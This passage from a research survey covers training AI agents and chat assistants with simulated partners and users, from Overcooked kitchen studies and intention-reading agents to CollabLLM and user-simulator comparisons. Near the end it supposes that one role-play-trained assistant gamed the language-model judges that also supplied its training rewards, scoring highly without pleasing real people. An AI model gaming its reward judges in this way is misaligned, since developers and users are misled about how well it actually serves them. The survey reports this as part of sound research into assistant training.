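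In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. They delivered significantly more soup with the new agent than with a self-play agent, an agent trained with an imitation model, or an agent from a group of 32 that had trained together (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred the new agent, though the preference over the imitation-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). The agents differed only in their training partners, so this is the most direct test with people of training an agent with a population of partners.

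Simulated games show which kind of variety mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered.

| Test partner | Partners at three skill levels | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Variety in skill mattered more than the number of partners. With the imitated human, an agent that had practiced with four others at three skill levels delivered 8.4 soups, compared with 4.7 for one that had practiced with 32 experts. With partners of varied skill, increasing the number from 32 to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8. The test with people confirmed that the less skilled partners were essential (p < 0.001). Real players stood still much of the time, which an expert agent rarely does.

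For an advisor, the equivalent of 32 experts would be an ambiguity set of rational users with slightly different thresholds. The kitchen results suggest that adding a few users who handle advice badly would help more than adding many more rational ones.

The study is weaker evidence that training with varied partners works better than training with human data. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games per layout, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and trained the imitation model on half of them. They report that their imitation models played about as well as the earlier ones, but more recordings might have produced a better practice partner.

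### Which kinds of variety help

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained a single agent to behave in varied ways by randomly changing its rewards or penalties for filling the pot, plating soup and delivering it. The agent practiced with itself, but its partner might tend to deliver soup in one game and avoid delivering it in the next.

In a test with 59 people, participants scored significantly higher with this agent than with an ordinary self-play agent in four of the five layouts. The exception was a kitchen where one cook does all three of those jobs and the other, played by the participant, only passes supplies. The changing rewards did not vary how a supplying cook behaved, so the agent had never practiced with a varied partner in the participants' role. The agent may also have learned less about useful teamwork because the random rewards sometimes discouraged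 its partner from cooking.

Models learned from recordings of people can also miss some human behavior. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by such models to the recordings of people from the 2019 study. The models did not cover the full range of ways people divided the cooking and delivering. An agent that does well with these models can therefore still meet real players unlike any it has been tested with.

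Later designs generate new partners instead of relying on a fixed list. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model of partners, which can combine simulated agents with small amounts of human data, and samples partners that resemble people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training to find partners that the agent handles badly, which is closer to a maximin objective than sampling partners evenly. Its human study had 40 participants, who each played six rounds with different agents on the two most complex layouts. A study of about 240 rounds can reliably detect only fairly large differences between agents.

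### People who read the AI's intentions

These simulated partners all follow set habits, but a real partner may also try to predict what the AI will do. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested whether an agent benefits from accounting for this.

In one of their games, a person and an AI move through separate grids. They earn a reward only if both reach the same kind of goal, either a star or a triangle. They can't communicate, but they see each other's moves. The researchers trained three agents, each with a different partner:

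- The self-play agent practiced with itself.
- The behavior agent practiced with a neural network that imitated people's recorded moves and took no account of what the AI was trying to do.
- The belief agent practiced with a modeled human who also guesses the AI's goal and responds to it.

The guess follows Bayes' rule. The probability of each goal is proportional to its initial probability times the chance that a player heading there would make the observed moves. Suppose the star and the triangle start out equally likely, and a player moves up 80% of the time when heading for the star and 40% of the time when heading for the triangle. The probability that the player is heading for the star is then 2/3 after one upward move and 4/5 after two.

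Pairing every agent with every modeled human gives a full grid of the kind needed to measure misspecification. The figures are average team rewards.

| Modeled human | Self-play agent | Behavior agent | Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the self-play agent | 0.783 | 0.478 | 0.616 |
| Follows recorded behavior | 0.593 | 0.758 | 0.455 |
| Also guesses the AI's goal | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.781 |

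Each modeled human did best with the agent trained for it. Agents trained for a different modeled human earned 0.05 to 0.30 less reward, a loss of 7% to 40% of the best reward available.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 300 workers to play with the three agents. The belief agent performed best with them, significantly better than the behavior agent (p < 0.0001). A designer who had only the grid would have chosen the self-play agent instead, because it has the highest average over the three modeled humans, the best worst case (0.593) and the smallest maximum regret (0.166, versus just over 0.30 for each of the others). If the designer dropped the self-play copy from the modeled humans because people don't play like that, the behavior agent would be the best choice under all three objectives.

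If people were a mix of the last two modeled humans, the belief agent would outperform the behavior agent only if more than about 85% of them guessed the AI's goal. Its success with real players suggests that most of them responded to the AI's apparent goal, at least in this game. But when people watched another agent's moves and had to say which of two goals it was heading for, they were right only 59% of the time. The belief agent could compensate by making its goal obvious. In one layout of a second game, it moved toward the star early on, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. With the self-play agent, which gave no clear sign of its goal, only 5 of 13 people chose the same goal as the AI.

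In that second game, the players shared one larger grid and also had to avoid colliding. The comparison included two agents, each trained with a population of eight partners. One was trained with the method of Strouse and colleagues, and the other with a variant that explicitly rewards diversity among the partners.

| Modeled human | Self-play | Population | Diverse population | Behavior | Belief |
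|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the self-play agent | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Follows recorded behavior | 0.490 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Also guesses the AI's goal | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.768 |

This time the belief agent ranks first under both the average objective and minimax regret, while the agent trained with the diverse population ranks first under maximin. With 400 workers, the belief agent again did significantly better than all the others, and the self-play agent did worst. The first population agent did not differ significantly from the behavior agent (p > 0.1), although the behavior agent's practice partner was trained on about 136,000 recorded human decisions and the population agents used no human data.

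Population training therefore protected against the worst mistake, assuming that people play like the AI, but training still had to account for people responding to the AI's intentions. Yu and colleagues used a quarter as many separately trained partners as the kitchen study, which may partly explain why their population agent did not outperform the one trained on human data.

### Assistants that practice conversation

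A conversation differs from both a game and a single piece of advice because the assistant usually begins without knowing exactly what the user wants and depends on the user to tell it. What the user writes next also depends on the assistant's last reply. Many tasks, such as drafting a personal statement, have no right answer to compare the result with. A wrong behavior model can therefore cause the assistant to mispredict both what users will tell it and how they will react.

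Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe a training loop for such assistants:

1. At some point in a conversation, the assistant writes several possible replies.
2. A second language model, instructed to play a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation from each reply for a few turns.
3. A scoring formula rates each continuation.
4. A reply's reward is its average score over the continuations.
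5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

Looking ahead lets a clarifying question earn credit for the work it saves later. The score for a conversation is

S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J,

where S measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, tokens counts the pieces of text that the user has to read or write, and J is another language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was. The middle term works like the cost of effort in team utility.

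The trained assistant did better than the original in all three simulated tasks. It answered 16.5% of hard math problems correctly, up from 11.0%, and 13.0% of its programs passed their tests, up from 9.3%. On document writing, its similarity score to the target articles rose from 32.2 to 36.8, with about a fifth less text per conversation. These tests used the same kind of simulated user as in training.

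In a further test, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people using an assistant that had only been told to ask questions and often asked unnecessary ones. So training an assistant with a simulated user can benefit real people. But Wu and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user in all their training, so we can't tell from their study how much a more realistic one would have improved the results.

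### Why simulated users are too easy

Most simulated users are chatbots told to act like a person. Developers have trained these chatbots to be helpful and clear, so they act as cooperative, well-organized users. Real users leave out details, rephrase requests confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that language models that are better assistants are worse at simulating users. They instead trained models to write like users. When one of these models played the user in coding and math conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

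Only the simulated user changed between the two tests, so this 17-point drop shows that an easy simulated user can make an assistant look much better than it is, but not that training with a harder one would produce a better assistant. If every assistant lost 17 points, a developer would still choose the same one.

Simulated users can also become more realistic in one respect without improving in another. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, compared simulated users with records of real conversations. In the training data, real users criticized the assistant in about 14% of their replies, praised it in about 1%, and did neither in the rest. Among prompted models from one family, larger ones were better at complaining when real users did, with scores rising from 57 to 72 out of 100, but their language became slightly less human,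 falling from 0.59 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training the largest of these models on real users' messages raised its language score to 0.86 but its complaint score only to 74. The prompted model Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest complaint score, 79, but this may be inflated because the same model had labeled the real complaints and judged the simulated ones.

Naous and colleagues also trained simulated users to rate each reply privately before responding, since people often notice a failure without mentioning it. They report that assistants trained with these users were better than those trained with prompted simulated users. Using the private ratings as rewards, instead of a separate judge, also cut the computation for training by more than half.

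### The same assistant trained with different users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives the clearest evidence about training. The researchers trained copies of one small language model with four different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, including the scoring. The first simulated user was a chatbot given the role-play instructions from *CollabLLM*. The second used the same instructions but began with a real person's opening message. The third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was a model trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

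The researchers then paired every assistant with each of the four simulated users and with a fifth that no assistant had encountered, which was trained on later WildChat conversations. Two language models scored the resulting conversations out of 100.

| Tested with | Untrained | Role-play | Real opening | Personalities | Trained on real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
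| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained on real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Trained on later users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Unlike in the games, the assistant trained for a given user did not always perform best with that user. The assistant in the last column scored highest in every row, even with role-played users it had never practiced with. The researchers suggest this was because it had been trained on a wider range of behavior. The assistant that practiced with simple role-play looked excellent when tested with the same simulated user, but fell about 10 points behind with more realistic ones. The gap between it and the real-opening assistant grew as conversations got longer.

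Real people were less impressed than the scores suggested. In writing tasks, 283 participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one at each of at least five turns. The role-play assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained on real users' messages won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the role-play one, with margins of error of about 4 points.

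The role-play assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with the most realistic simulated users, but people saw no improvement. The assistant may have learned to get high scores from the judges in the table, since the same language models had supplied its training rewards. On WildBench, which uses held-out tasks from real users and different judges, its win rate against the untrained assistant was a modest 55.4%.

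This result is hard to reconcile with the benefits people got from *CollabLLM*, which used almost the same role-play instructions and similar writing tasks. But that project trained a larger assistant, used a different model to play the user, and included conversation length in its reward. Role-played users can evidently be good enough for training, but developers can't count on it.

The kind of task matters too. On WildBench, the assistant trained on real users' messages met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements for creative writing than the role-play assistant did, but the two did not differ significantly on math or coding. Success in math and coding depends more on solving the problem than on finding out what the user wants. The human test covered only writing, where the choice of simulated user seems to matter most.

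Using more capable models to role-play the personality-based simulated user did not improve the trained assistant, whose win rate on WildBench stayed between 60% and 63%. By contrast, using a larger model for the simulated user trained on real messages raised the assistant's win rate from 68% to 75%.

### Whether mixing simulated users helps

Training with the pool of personalities comes closest in that study to training over a population. Compared with training on the real-opening user, it raised scores with the two most realistic test users by about 2 points, but the two assistants nearly tied in a direct comparison on WildBench, at 51% to 49%. Learning from real users' messages produced a larger gain, with a 58.5% win rate over the personality-trained assistant.

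The personalities may have added too little variety because one cooperative chatbot played them all, much like practicing in the kitchen with 32 experts who differ mainly in style. Bao and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from training their booking agent on a mix of users. Combining several models trained on different groups of real users might be more promising. Strouse and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that practiced with several imitation models, instead of one, were more robust with unfamiliar artificial partners, and they suggest testing this with people.
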